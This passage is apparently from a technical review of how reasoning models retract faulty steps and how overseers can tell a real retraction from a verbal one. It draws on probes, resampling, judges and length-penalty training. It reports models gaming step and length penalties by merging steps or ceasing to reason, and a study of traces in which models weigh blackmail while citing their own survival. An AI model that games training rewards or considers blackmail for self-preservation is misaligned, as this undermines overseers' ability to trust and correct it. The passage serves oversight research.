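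Training can improve a model's recovery from errors. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) built 193 pairs of partial solutions that differed by one digit in the last intermediate step. After reinforcement learning, a model recovered from the wrong digit in 43% to 53% of cases. When its answers were made longer without that training, it recovered in at most 18%. Even after training, about half of the errors still led to a wrong answer, though again the model had to find the error before it could withdraw it.

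### Retracting too much

The problem discussed so far is that wrong text keeps its influence. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi tested for the opposite problem. They gave ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a question and some evidence, recorded the answer, then withdrew part of the evidence and asked again.

In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The answer is B. If the user withdraws B's priority, the answer is still B, because B has the highest score. If A had scored 10, withdrawing B's priority would have changed the answer to A.

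All ten models answered the first question correctly every time. After the retraction, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. A model that always repeated its first answer would score 0% on the first kind of case and 100% on the second, while one that always switched would score 0% on the second. The models were therefore much closer to always switching than to always repeating their first answer.

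Brief reasoning before the second answer helped:

| Task | Answer should stay: direct (%) | Answer should stay: brief reasoning (%) | Answer should change: direct (%) | Answer should change: brief reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| bAbI (keeping track of changes) | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |

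The fault is not universal, and on bAbI direct answers were worse when the answer should change. Models also differed widely. On the candidate task, Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer 91.1% of the time, while Qwen3-14B did so only 17.1% of the time. Before the retraction, accuracy on the two logic tasks was only 63.1% and 52.7%, so the retraction did not cause every later mistake.

In terms of truth maintenance, these models treat a conclusion as unsupported when only one of its justifications has failed. In the counting problem, such a model might discard the 67 after finding a mistake in one of two independent ways of reaching it.

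Park and colleagues tried to correct the fault by asking five of the models to consider the remaining evidence, but this raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average in cases where the answer should stand. Training on examples of the same task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But training on the candidate task alone raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned the pattern of that task more than a general way of reassessing evidence.

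In these tests the user makes the retraction and then repeats the question, which a model might take as a hint that its answer was wrong. A model that retracts a step within its own trace gets no such hint. The models tested were also fairly small and reasoned briefly or not at all. Brief reasoning closed about half the gap on the candidate task, so longer reasoning might close more of it.

If a model doesn't work out its answer again from the remaining evidence after retracting a step, a wrong draft can keep influencing the answer, or the retraction can go too far. An overseer should therefore look for this recalculation, as at s5 in trace A, because even a changed answer doesn't show that the model recalculated.

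### Tests on models from late 2026

Guo and colleagues also tested two more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the models logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then asked what a particular slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, although nine of Opus's other attempts ran out of space. Both were right in all 40 cases when they were given the final state directly. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the difficult part is working out the current state from the history.

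These logs are much harder than a retraction because each operation depends on earlier ones. Strong models did well when the history was simpler. In planning and purchasing tasks whose constraints changed partway through, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and their other attempts were incomplete or invalid.

Irrelevant text has little effect on the average accuracy of recent models. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), such text shifted the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by at most 2.1 percentage points without reasoning and at most 0.6 with it, though some individual answers changed. This is only weak evidence about withdrawn steps, because a wrong step about the same problem is more likely to mislead a model than irrelevant text is.

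Models can also keep their first answer as new evidence arrives if nobody prompts them to reconsider. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, evidence about cyberattacks in four to six instalments. After each instalment, the model named the group it considered responsible. In 78.5% of 400 cases, the model named the same group every time, and in only 7 cases did it move from a wrong first answer to a right final one. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so longer reasoning might have produced more revisions.

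None of these tests edits the reasoning trace of a leading model. Outside researchers usually can't, because the companies that run such models don't let them insert or delete text in the trace. The smaller losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that stronger models resist wrong text better, but it is still unknown how strongly the newest models respond to their own withdrawn steps.

### Removing withdrawn text

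If withdrawn text can mislead a model, one remedy is to remove it from the context. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) trains models to put exploratory reasoning and its outcome in separately marked passages. Software can then drop the exploration and keep the outcome, so later steps don't draw on the discarded attempts.

Feng and colleagues' results suggest that such a summary often works nearly as well as deletion. For DeepSeek-R1, summarising a failed branch kept most of the gain from deleting it. In GPT-oss-120B's traces, however, summarising the first failed branch raised success by only 1.5 points, while deleting it raised success by 8.4. Naming the failed approach in a summary may be enough to make the model try it again. Deleting the branch entirely is also risky, because the model would have no record of the failure and could repeat the same approach.

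Developers can prune the model's context and still keep the full trace for the overseer.

### A fault or a warning sign

A failed step can count against a trace in two ways. It can make the answer wrong or unsupported, or it can be a sign that the model is struggling and so more likely to make other mistakes. A high failed-step fraction is good evidence that the model is struggling, even if the abandoned branches themselves cause no harm.

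The three traces on the counting problem show why an overseer shouldn't treat a sign of faulty reasoning, such as a withdrawn step, as the fault itself. In trace A, the model withdraws the 34 and replaces the 84, so two of its seven steps have failed (0.29). In traces B and C, it withdraws only the 34 and goes on using the 84. An overseer who marked only the 34 as failed would count one failed step in six (0.17). If the overseer then chose the trace with the lowest fraction of failed steps, they would reject trace A, the only sound one, because its model corrected its mistake more thoroughly.

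Evidence from several models supports using failed steps as a warning. In AbductionBench, wrong traces contained more backtracking and more expressions of uncertainty around their midpoint than right ones. The earliest sign was an unresolved contradiction, which was more common in wrong traces from the first steps onwards. Salimi and colleagues compared traces within each set of questions rather than on the same question, so harder questions may account for some of the difference. They also used a language model to label the traces and did not systematically check its labels.

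A comparison of reasoning models with ordinary models points the other way. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found logical failures in 51.1% of answers by models trained to reason at length and 41.4% of answers by ordinary models. The reasoning models recovered from failures much more often, including two to three times as often on one set of visual puzzles. These recoveries raised their accuracy overall, but on LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher.

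The two findings are compatible. For a given question and model, a trace with many failed steps is less likely to be right than one with few. But a model that fails and recovers can do better than one that rarely tries anything it might have to withdraw. A user can therefore treat a high fraction of failed steps as a reason to check the answer more carefully or ask for another attempt, without penalizing any particular step.

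A model can also make a mistake without triggering this warning. Its failed-step fraction is zero if it misreads the question and then reasons smoothly to the end, or if it never notices its mistake.

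## Whether an overseer can recognise a real retraction

To apply the middle view, an overseer has to work out whether an answer still depends on a withdrawn step. The model's wording doesn't reliably show this, because a model can write that it retracts a claim and still use it, or stop using a claim without writing that it has.

### Four cases to tell apart

Each example in the table continues from s3 of the counting problem, where the model has wrongly counted 34 multiples of 3 and added them to 50 to get 84.

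| Case | How the trace continues | Does the answer rest on the 34? |
|---|---|---|
| A retraction that works | "Wait, there are 33. Together that makes 83. 83 − 16 = 67." | No |
| A retraction in words only | "Wait, there are 33. 84 − 16 = 68." | Yes, through the 84 |
| A silent correction | "Now subtract the 16 multiples of 6. 83 − 16 = 67." | No |
| An abandoned branch that the model takes up again | "Alternatively, list the numbers divisible by neither. That's slow. Back to the 84: 84 − 16 = 68." | Yes, through the 84 |

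An overseer who judged steps by their wording would accept the retraction that was made only in words and reject the silent correction. The overseer might also stop watching the 84 in the last example once the model had moved on.

Silent corrections are hard to judge under the middle view. The 67 doesn't depend on the 34, so the 34 is not a live error. But the trace doesn't show where the 83 came from, so the overseer needs some other reason to trust the answer.

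### Silent corrections

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. A careful reader can spot this without access to the model, because the two numbers conflict.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) produced such cases deliberately by inserting an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open models and letting them continue. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, three small versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer after reasoning that ended in a wrong one in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. In one case the reasoning ended with $20, but the final answer was $18, which was correct. Qwen3-4B corrected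 the mistake in its reasoning more often, in 42.7% of cases, and gave the right answer without a visible correction in 20.1%.

The models also recovered on new problems that the researchers wrote in the same style, so they had not simply memorised the answers. They recovered even when the researchers hid the question, which means they must have been getting some information from the faulty reasoning.

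Silent correction is much rarer when the mistake is the model's own. Without inserted errors, at most 1.9% of GSM8K traces combined wrong reasoning with a right answer. This is partly because few traces contained wrong reasoning. Among those that did, the models answered correctly in roughly 5% to 11% of cases. A model is probably better at recovering from a slip it wouldn't normally make than from one it is prone to make.

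Difficulty matters too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a correct solution, cut the solution off there and had the model continue. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B responded on GSM8K, MMLU (a knowledge test) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

| Test | Silently ignored the change (%) | Corrected it in words (%) | Reached a wrong answer (%) |
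|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The model needed the written steps to solve the harder problems, but it could solve the easy ones without relying on them, so a wrong step there did little damage.

A language model judge sorted the recoveries into silent and open ones, and the share it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its prompt. People found the distinction much easier, and two annotators who independently labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them. Their joint verdict matched the judge's original labels only 76.0% of the time, mostly because the judge had reported open corrections that neither annotator could find. An overseer who uses a judge to count retractions should therefore check a sample by hand.

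Precise definitions may help. *Features as Rewards* (2026) has a judge decide whether a model maintains, retracts or corrects a doubtful statement, and counts saying "X is wrong" without a replacement as a retraction. But this only classifies the remark, so someone still has to find out whether the model acted on it.

### Checks that change nothing

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then check it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that these checks rarely led to a real correction. DeepSeek-R1's checks turned only five wrong answers into right ones, and all five were changes of format. The checks of QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected no wrong answers and made three right answers wrong. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning without looking for the cause of a possible mistake.

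In one of the rarer, better examples, a model working on a geometry problem detects that a quadrilateral with an area of 288 can't fit inside a triangle with an area of 81. It traces the conflict to coordinates that were only meant for drawing the diagram, and starts again without them. An overseer can test a retraction like this one because the model identifies the source of the conflict, and any later use of those coordinates would show that the retraction had failed.

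Chen and colleagues also took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each trace after that answer, and asked the model to reflect more fully, including on the cause of the mistake and a change of strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the answers. Some of these would probably have been corrected on any second attempt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra reflection contributed. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, checked itself more effectively without this help.

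A model may also keep repairing the effects of a mistake without correcting the mistake itself. In a case study in *When the Chain Breaks*, a user followed links back through a 97-step trace, from the answer to an early borrowing mistake in a digit-by-digit calculation. The mistake kept producing impossible values, such as 10 for a single digit, and each time the model adjusted earlier digits. An overseer who counted these adjustments as retractions would conclude that the model was correcting itself diligently, even though the borrowing mistake remained.

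### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure how much each step affects the answer. Their True-Thinking Score works as follows:

1. Take the answer that the model gives after its full trace.
2. Cut the trace after the step in question, add "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to that same answer.
3. Repeat this with the numbers in the step changed by between 1 and 3. If the step contains no numbers, leave it out instead.
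4. Repeat both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well.

If P is the probability recorded each time, the score is

½ × (|P(context intact, step intact) − P(context intact, step altered)| + |P(context altered, step intact) − P(context altered, step altered)|)

The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier steps are intact. The second measures whether the step can lead the model towards the answer when the earlier steps no longer support it. Without the second, a useful step could score close to zero just because an earlier step had already determined the answer.

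Here are some invented probabilities of answering 67 after the retraction at s4 in trace A:

| | s4 as written | s4 altered |
|---|---|---|
| s1 to s3 as written | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| s1 to s3 altered | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two differences are 0.30 and 0.10, so s4 scores 0.20.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On problems from MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one trace, the model finds that the side of an octagon is about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", tries to calculate the value more accurately, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

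### What small numerical changes can and cannot show

A check can be genuine even if it has a low score. The octagon check confirmed an answer that was already right, so it had nothing to change, as when a person checks a sum that turns out to be correct.

Cases where a check should have changed the answer are more revealing. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the steps before some low-scoring self-checks but left the checks themselves correct. They then studied the cases where the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. Much as in trace B, the right information was in the trace and the model didn't use it. Adjusting the model's internal activations to give the check more weight corrected up to about 51% of these errors.

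Low-scoring steps also seemed unimportant when the researchers removed many of them together. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. If many low-scoring steps had been important but interchangeable, removing the lowest-scoring half together should have reduced accuracy more.

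Two other limits matter more for retractions. If someone changes "3 × 34 is 102" to "3 × 34 is 104", the model can notice the error and silently correct it, as Phan and colleagues' models did. The answer then stays the same even though the model may have read the step closely. Altered text can also be unlike anything the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into traces in which models were considering blackmail or whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had small, unstable effects. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. Small effects from artificial edits are therefore weak evidence that a step doesn't matter.

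The score also can't distinguish trace A from trace B at the retraction. The model has to answer immediately after s4, when the two traces are still identical. If 67 and 68 are the only possible answers, any change that lowers the probability of 67 by 0.30 raises the probability of 68 by 0.30. The formula ignores the sign, so s4 gets the same score in both traces. The retraction works in trace A because of the new sum at s5, which comes after the measurement.

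An overseer can't tell from the 84's score at s3 whether the 84 still affects the final answer, because the model gives its forced answer before it writes the retraction. To find out, the overseer would have to change the 84, keep the later steps that don't use it, and see whether the final answer changes.

### Returns to abandoned branches

The fourth case, in which the model returns to an abandoned branch, is common in at least one model. Li and colleagues used ARBOR to track whether Qwen3-8B returned to abandoned branches that could still have led to a solution.

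| | Logic puzzles (%) | Game of 24 (%) | Planning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned after abandoning the branch | 42.9 | 70.7 | 22.0 |
| Returned after wrongly rejecting the branch | 21 | 18 | 1.5 |

An overseer can't assume that an abandoned branch is closed, and even an explicit rejection isn't always final. But the figures for abandonment are uncertain. Experts confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR had flagged as abandoning a viable branch. The text rarely made clear whether the branch could still have succeeded.

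Models seldom make it explicit when they return to a branch they have rejected. When Qwen3-8B derived something from a rejected branch, it did so without explicitly reopening the branch 84.2% of the time on the logic puzzles and 96.5% in the Game of 24. The median gap between the rejection and the return was 12 steps on the puzzles and 79 in the game. An overseer who compared each step only with the few before it would miss most of the returns in the game.

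Few of these returns affect the answer. When the rejection was right, the rederived result helped support the final answer in 1.1% of cases on the puzzles, 0.5% in the game and 14.9% in planning. When the rejection was wrong, this happened in 33.4% of cases on the puzzles, so some silent returns repaired a bad retraction. An overseer should treat a return as a reason to re-examine the branch and judge it on its merits.

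### When a model retracts

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studied what happens inside a model when it takes back an answer. The researchers asked three ordinary language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." They collected wrong answers that the models could recognise as wrong. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then put the wrong answer back and let the model continue writing.

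Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 14.8% on another. The other two models retracted between 1.5% and 13.2%. Between 77% and 99% of the retractions were of wrong answers. But the models did not retract most of their wrong answers, so the lack of a retraction was poor evidence that an answer was right, even on questions the model had enough knowledge to settle.

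To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell true answers from false ones. They call its output the model's internal belief. When they tested the probe on questions unrelated to those it was trained on, it predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

Shifting the models' activations towards "incorrect" made them retract more than 70% of their answers, including right ones, and shifting them towards "correct" almost eliminated retractions. Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Llama usually stopped straight after its answer, and adding the word "is" raised its retractions of wrong answers on the first set from 25.8% to 57.4%.

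A retraction is therefore evidence of how the model assessed the claim at that moment, and only indirect evidence that the claim was false. It isn't evidence that later steps will avoid the claim. Yang and Jia deliberately left out reasoning models, which retract far more often, so the low retraction rates they found don't apply to long reasoning traces. The link between internal belief and retraction might still hold there, but their experiments don't test this.

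### How well detectors do in long traces

In February 2025, AI judges were poor at finding errors in long traces. On DeltaBench, a set of annotated traces compiled by He and colleagues, the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of only 40.8%. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, and DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own traces than on other models' traces. The annotations don't record whether a later section reuses something the model had withdrawn.

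Detection has improved considerably since then. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested language models as judges of long agent runs. GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 69.9% on software repairs, 87.2% on command-line tasks and 80.0% on BixBench, a biology test. These tasks differ from DeltaBench's, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On the repairs, GPT-5.5 found 82% of the failures, but 39% of its flags were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 found 32% of the failures. Both developers have since released newer models, which may be better judges.

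Judges wrongly reject some proofs and wrongly pass others even when the proofs are finished and contain no withdrawn steps. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 proofs and wrongly passed 112. It was too strict in all but one of the wrong rejections. When it wrongly passed a proof, it had most often accepted an unjustified leap in the argument.

Checking only calculations misses most failures. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 67.1% of failed solutions to mathematical problems contained no false equation. Many of the models had misread the question or followed a wrong plan. Trace B is similar from s4 onwards, since 84 − 16 = 68 is correct.

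Recent tests also give little evidence about false alarms on withdrawn errors. *ReasoningLens* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to remove traces that already contain errors and then insert errors into the rest, which probably leaves few errors that the model writing the trace had itself withdrawn. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) scores a detector on whether it finds the first wrong step, which in trace A is the harmless 34. The most relevant evidence is still the 2025 comparison in which three process reward models judged repaired solutions less accurately than error-free ones.

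### Searching the text for reuse

The cheapest check is to look for withdrawn claims in the rest of the trace. For trace B, it works like this:

1. Find the retraction. At s4, the model withdraws the 34.
2. List what the model derived from the withdrawn claim. At s3, it got the 84 by adding 34 to 50.
3. Search everything after the retraction for these values.
4. Read each match to see whether the model uses the value or only mentions it.

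The 34 doesn't appear after s4, so a search for the withdrawn number alone would find no problem. A search for 84 finds "84 − 16 = 68" at s6, where the model uses the value to reach its answer. The model therefore retracted the step only in words. The same search flags trace C and finds nothing in trace A.

Step 3 takes almost no effort, but its result depends on step 2, and language models often miss links between steps or add false ones. The search also fails when the model uses a value without writing it. If s6 had read "Take away the 16 I counted twice, which leaves 68", the search would not have found 84 there.

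In arithmetic, the overseer can close this gap by working out the answer again from the claims that survive:

| Trace | Surviving claims | Result | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 + 33 − 16 | 67 | 67 |
| B | 50 + 33 − 16 | 67 | 68 |
| C | 50 + 33 − 17 | 66 | 67 |

The mismatch exposes B and C no matter how the model words its last step. A silent correction also produces a mismatch, because the uncorrected 34 would still be on the list of surviving claims. In that case, the overseer would know that the written steps don't lead to the answer, but not whether the answer is wrong. Outside mathematics, an overseer can rarely recalculate a conclusion this precisely.

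### Deleting the step and sampling again

A more direct test is to remove a step, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. But models often write the same content again, so Macar and colleagues repeat the removal until it no longer comes back. They define the step's resilience as the number of rounds this takes. They then compare the answers in continuations where the content never returns with the answers when the step is present.

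In the blackmail scenarios, sentences appealing to the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds of deletion, and removing them barely changed the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected the decision more. Deleting a planning sentence only once would have understated its importance, because the plan could return later.

To test a retraction, the overseer should remove the withdrawn material from the trace's later steps and keep the rest. Restarting the model from s2 would give the same result for traces A, B and C, because they are identical through s4. That result would show how dangerous it is to write 34 at that point, but not which of the three traces recovered from it.

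In trace B, that means cutting the trace after s5, deleting s2 and s3, and letting the model finish it several times. Without the 84, the model would have to add 50 and 33 and would probably answer 67 instead of 68. In trace A, the 83 at s5 would still be there, so the answer should stay at 67. Deleting only s2 from trace B would leave the 84 in place, and the trace could wrongly pass the test.

Macar and colleagues sampled 100 continuations per sentence, which comes to 40,000 for a trace of 400 sentences. An overseer that tested only five withdrawn steps would need 500, which is practical for an important decision but not for every trace. The overseer must also be able to edit the trace and restart the model partway through, which companies rarely allow outsiders to do.

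### Reading internal states

A probe can pick up signs of an error that the text doesn't show. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict whether a trace was correct. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.79 from the first step alone. A classifier that used only the surface of the text scored 0.59. The models' stated confidence differed little between wrong and right traces, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong ones and 4.87 for right ones.

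A trained probe takes little compute to run, but this one predicts only whether the whole trace is right. It might flag trace B without showing that the 84 is the problem. A developer could instead train a probe to recognise live errors. Li and colleagues suggest using ARBOR's labels to train a probe that warns of failures, but they haven't tested the idea.

Such a probe would need accurate labels. Jia and Mu first trained theirs on labels from a simple rule that looked for words like "wait" and "actually", and it predicted the model's behaviour with 99.9% accuracy. When they replaced the labels with better ones from a language model, accuracy fell to 75.0%. The first probe had mostly learned to detect which kind of error the researchers had inserted.

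The table compares the three checks.

| Check | What it requires | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for reuse | The full trace and a list of dependent steps | Reuse without the same words or numbers | A harmless mention, or an unrelated claim with the same number |
| Deleting and sampling again | Many continuations and the ability to edit the trace | Errors that remain in a step nobody deleted | Chance differences between samples |
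| Reading internal states | Access to activations and well-labelled training data | Which step is at fault | Patterns in the training data that have nothing to do with retraction |

Searching for reuse is the obvious first step because it is the only one of the three methods that an outside overseer can apply to every full trace. Developers can save resampling for when the search is inconclusive or the answer matters a great deal, and use a probe's warnings to decide which traces to examine first. An outside overseer who sees only a summary of the trace can't do any of this reliably.

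## What penalising tentative steps costs, and when it is worth it

An overseer who can't tell a real retraction from an empty one could penalise both. A false alarm wastes some time when a user is checking an answer, but in training the model adapts to the penalty and may stop writing the steps that would have corrected its mistakes. The closest evidence comes from training that penalises long traces, which also penalises repairs because they always take extra text.

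### Penalties on extra steps

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, penalised the number of steps in traces by two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their method, Step Pruner, treats each paragraph as a step and samples several responses to the same problem. If S* is the number of steps in the shortest correct response, a response with S steps earns

v − β × max(0, S − S*)

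where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.01. Suppose a model answers the counting problem four times, once with a clean five-step solution and once with each of the three traces:

| Response | Steps | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean solution | 5 | 67 | 1.00 |
| Trace A | 7 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Trace B | 6 | 68 | −0.01 |
| Trace C | 6 | 67 | 0.99 |

Trace C gets a higher reward than trace A because it leaves out the step that redoes the sum. This small difference matters because Step Pruner uses DeepSeek-AI's method, which rescales the rewards within each group. If two of the four responses were clean and the other two were like trace A, the rewards of 1.00 and 0.98 would become credits of +1 and −1. A β ten times smaller would give the same credits. Training would then make every step of trace A less likely, including the correction.

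*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for right answers often makes models worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

Step Pruner itself did well. The table shows results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model and for a version trained with a penalty on tokens instead of steps.

| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Step penalty (%) | Token penalty (%) | Tokens before | Tokens, step penalty | Tokens, token penalty |
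|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 14,839 | 4,502 | 3,165 |
| GPQA (science) | 52.0 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 8,195 | 3,925 | 3,021 |
| MATH500 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 64.2 | 4,053 | 1,353 | 598 |
| GSM8K | 85.6 | 89.0 | 66.6 | 508 | 344 | 92 |

With the step penalty, traces became much shorter and accuracy roughly held, with a loss of one problem out of 30 on AIME. A smaller share of sentences explored alternatives or checked and corrected earlier steps, as classified by a language model. Much of this exploration and checking was apparently unnecessary on these tests. But ordinary training on the same problems improved several scores, so comparing with the untrained model may hide some of the accuracy lost to the penalty.

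The token penalty did far more damage, but it was also much stronger. It was 0.001 per token, so 1,000 tokens were enough to cancel the reward for a right answer, whereas a penalty of 0.01 per step would take 100 extra steps to do so.

Models also learned to game both kinds of penalty. Under the step penalty, they began merging several steps into one paragraph, much as PURE's models had learned to write a single very long step. Wu and colleagues therefore stopped training once responses stopped getting shorter. Under ShorterBetter, an existing token-based method, a model kept shortening its reasoning until, after more than 600 training steps, it wrote none.

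### When models stop reasoning too early

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, test whether a model writes too much or too little by correlating length with correctness across a group of responses to the same question. A negative correlation means that shorter responses are more often right, so the model probably writes more than it needs to. If the correlation is positive, longer responses are more often right, and further shortening is likely to remove useful reasoning.

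In the experiments, the correlation was negative at first and moved towards zero during training with a length penalty. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

They also compared length penalties with ordinary training on right answers, which is fairer than comparing them with the untrained model. The table shows averages across seven sets of mathematics problems. The relative penalty compares each response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same question, and the fixed penalty uses a set length limit.

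| Training | Qwen3-4B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B tokens | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 8,809 | 68.9 | 9,250 |
| Right answers only | 69.5 | 5,689 | 70.6 | 5,998 |
| Relative length penalty | 60.3 | 2,993 | 64.4 | 3,967 |
| Fixed length penalty | 66.3 | 4,712 | 67.6 | 4,311 |
| Extra credit for the shortest right answer | 71.3 | 4,716 | 71.7 | 5,133 |

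The relative penalty reduced accuracy most on hard problems. It lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 61.9% to 43.8%, but on the much easier GSM8K only from 94.8% to 93.3%. An overseer who tested the penalty only on easy problems would have missed most of the harm.

The last row is Wang and colleagues' own method, which has no length penalty but gives extra credit to the shortest correct response in each group. For Qwen3-4B, its traces were almost exactly as long as those produced under the fixed penalty, but accuracy was five points higher. So the damage from the fixed penalty can't have come from the shorter traces alone. But the method still relies on final answers to identify good traces. If traces A and C were the only correct responses to the counting problem, C would get the extra credit.

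Small models that already write short responses can shorten them less before accuracy falls. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a length penalty to a model with about a billion parameters. After 50 training steps, its average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

A length penalty can even make traces longer. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty that subtracted the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, from the reward for a right answer. Qwen3-4B's responses became shorter at first and stayed accurate. Later the average length rose again, mainly because wrong responses grew longer. The researchers suspect that the model had lost some of its ability to finish a valid solution and was producing incoherent text. Rewarding length didn't fix the problem, because traces became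 longer and increasingly repetitive.

They also found that accuracy barely changed with length on questions that a model nearly always or almost never got right. On questions it got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. A model also has the most to gain from retracting a mistake on these questions, because it can solve them but often doesn't.

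The paper's own method, CARE, decides separately for each question whether to reward or penalise length. It sorts the sampled responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. For example, if three of the four shortest responses are right and only one of the four longest is, CARE penalises length on that question. If the longer half does better, it rewards length, and if the halves tie, it does neither. CARE raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over ordinary training on HMMT 2026, and its traces were up to 37% shorter on average than the untrained model's.

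### Length that training itself produces

Some of the text that a penalty removes was not useful exploration. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that models write long traces partly because of how training calculates the loss, the quantity it is meant to reduce.

In PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning, the reward arrives at the end of a response and the loss is averaged over all its tokens. With the usual settings, doubling the length of a response that ends in a wrong answer roughly halves its average loss. Training therefore favours longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

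The lengths they measured fit this account. One 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 3,204 tokens on MATH500 when its answer was right and 10,436 when it was wrong. Hard problems probably explain part of the gap, since the averages aren't matched by question.

Fatemi and colleagues propose a second phase of training on problems that the model can solve at least occasionally. They report that this made traces considerably shorter without a length penalty, while accuracy held or improved. A developer who only wants shorter traces can therefore avoid penalising withdrawn steps.

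### Sparing the steps that help

Another option is to put most of the penalty on steps that don't bring the model closer to the right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with a method called SWAP. After each step k, they measure the average log-probability per token, ℓ(k), that the model gives to the right answer. The step's gain is

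g(k) = ℓ(k) − ℓ(k−1)

If a response is longer than the median correct response to the same question, SWAP calculates one total penalty and divides it among the steps. Each step's share is proportional to exp(−g(k) ÷ τ), where g(k) is the step's gain and τ is a constant, so steps with lower gains receive more of the penalty.

This puts much more of the penalty on a mistake than on its correction. Suppose that in trace A the probability of the right answer is 0.6 after s1, 0.2 after s2 and s3, and 0.7 after s4. The gain at s2 is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.6), or −1.10, and the gain at s4 is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2), or +1.25. If τ is 1, the wrong count at s2 receives about ten times as much of the penalty as the correction at s4.

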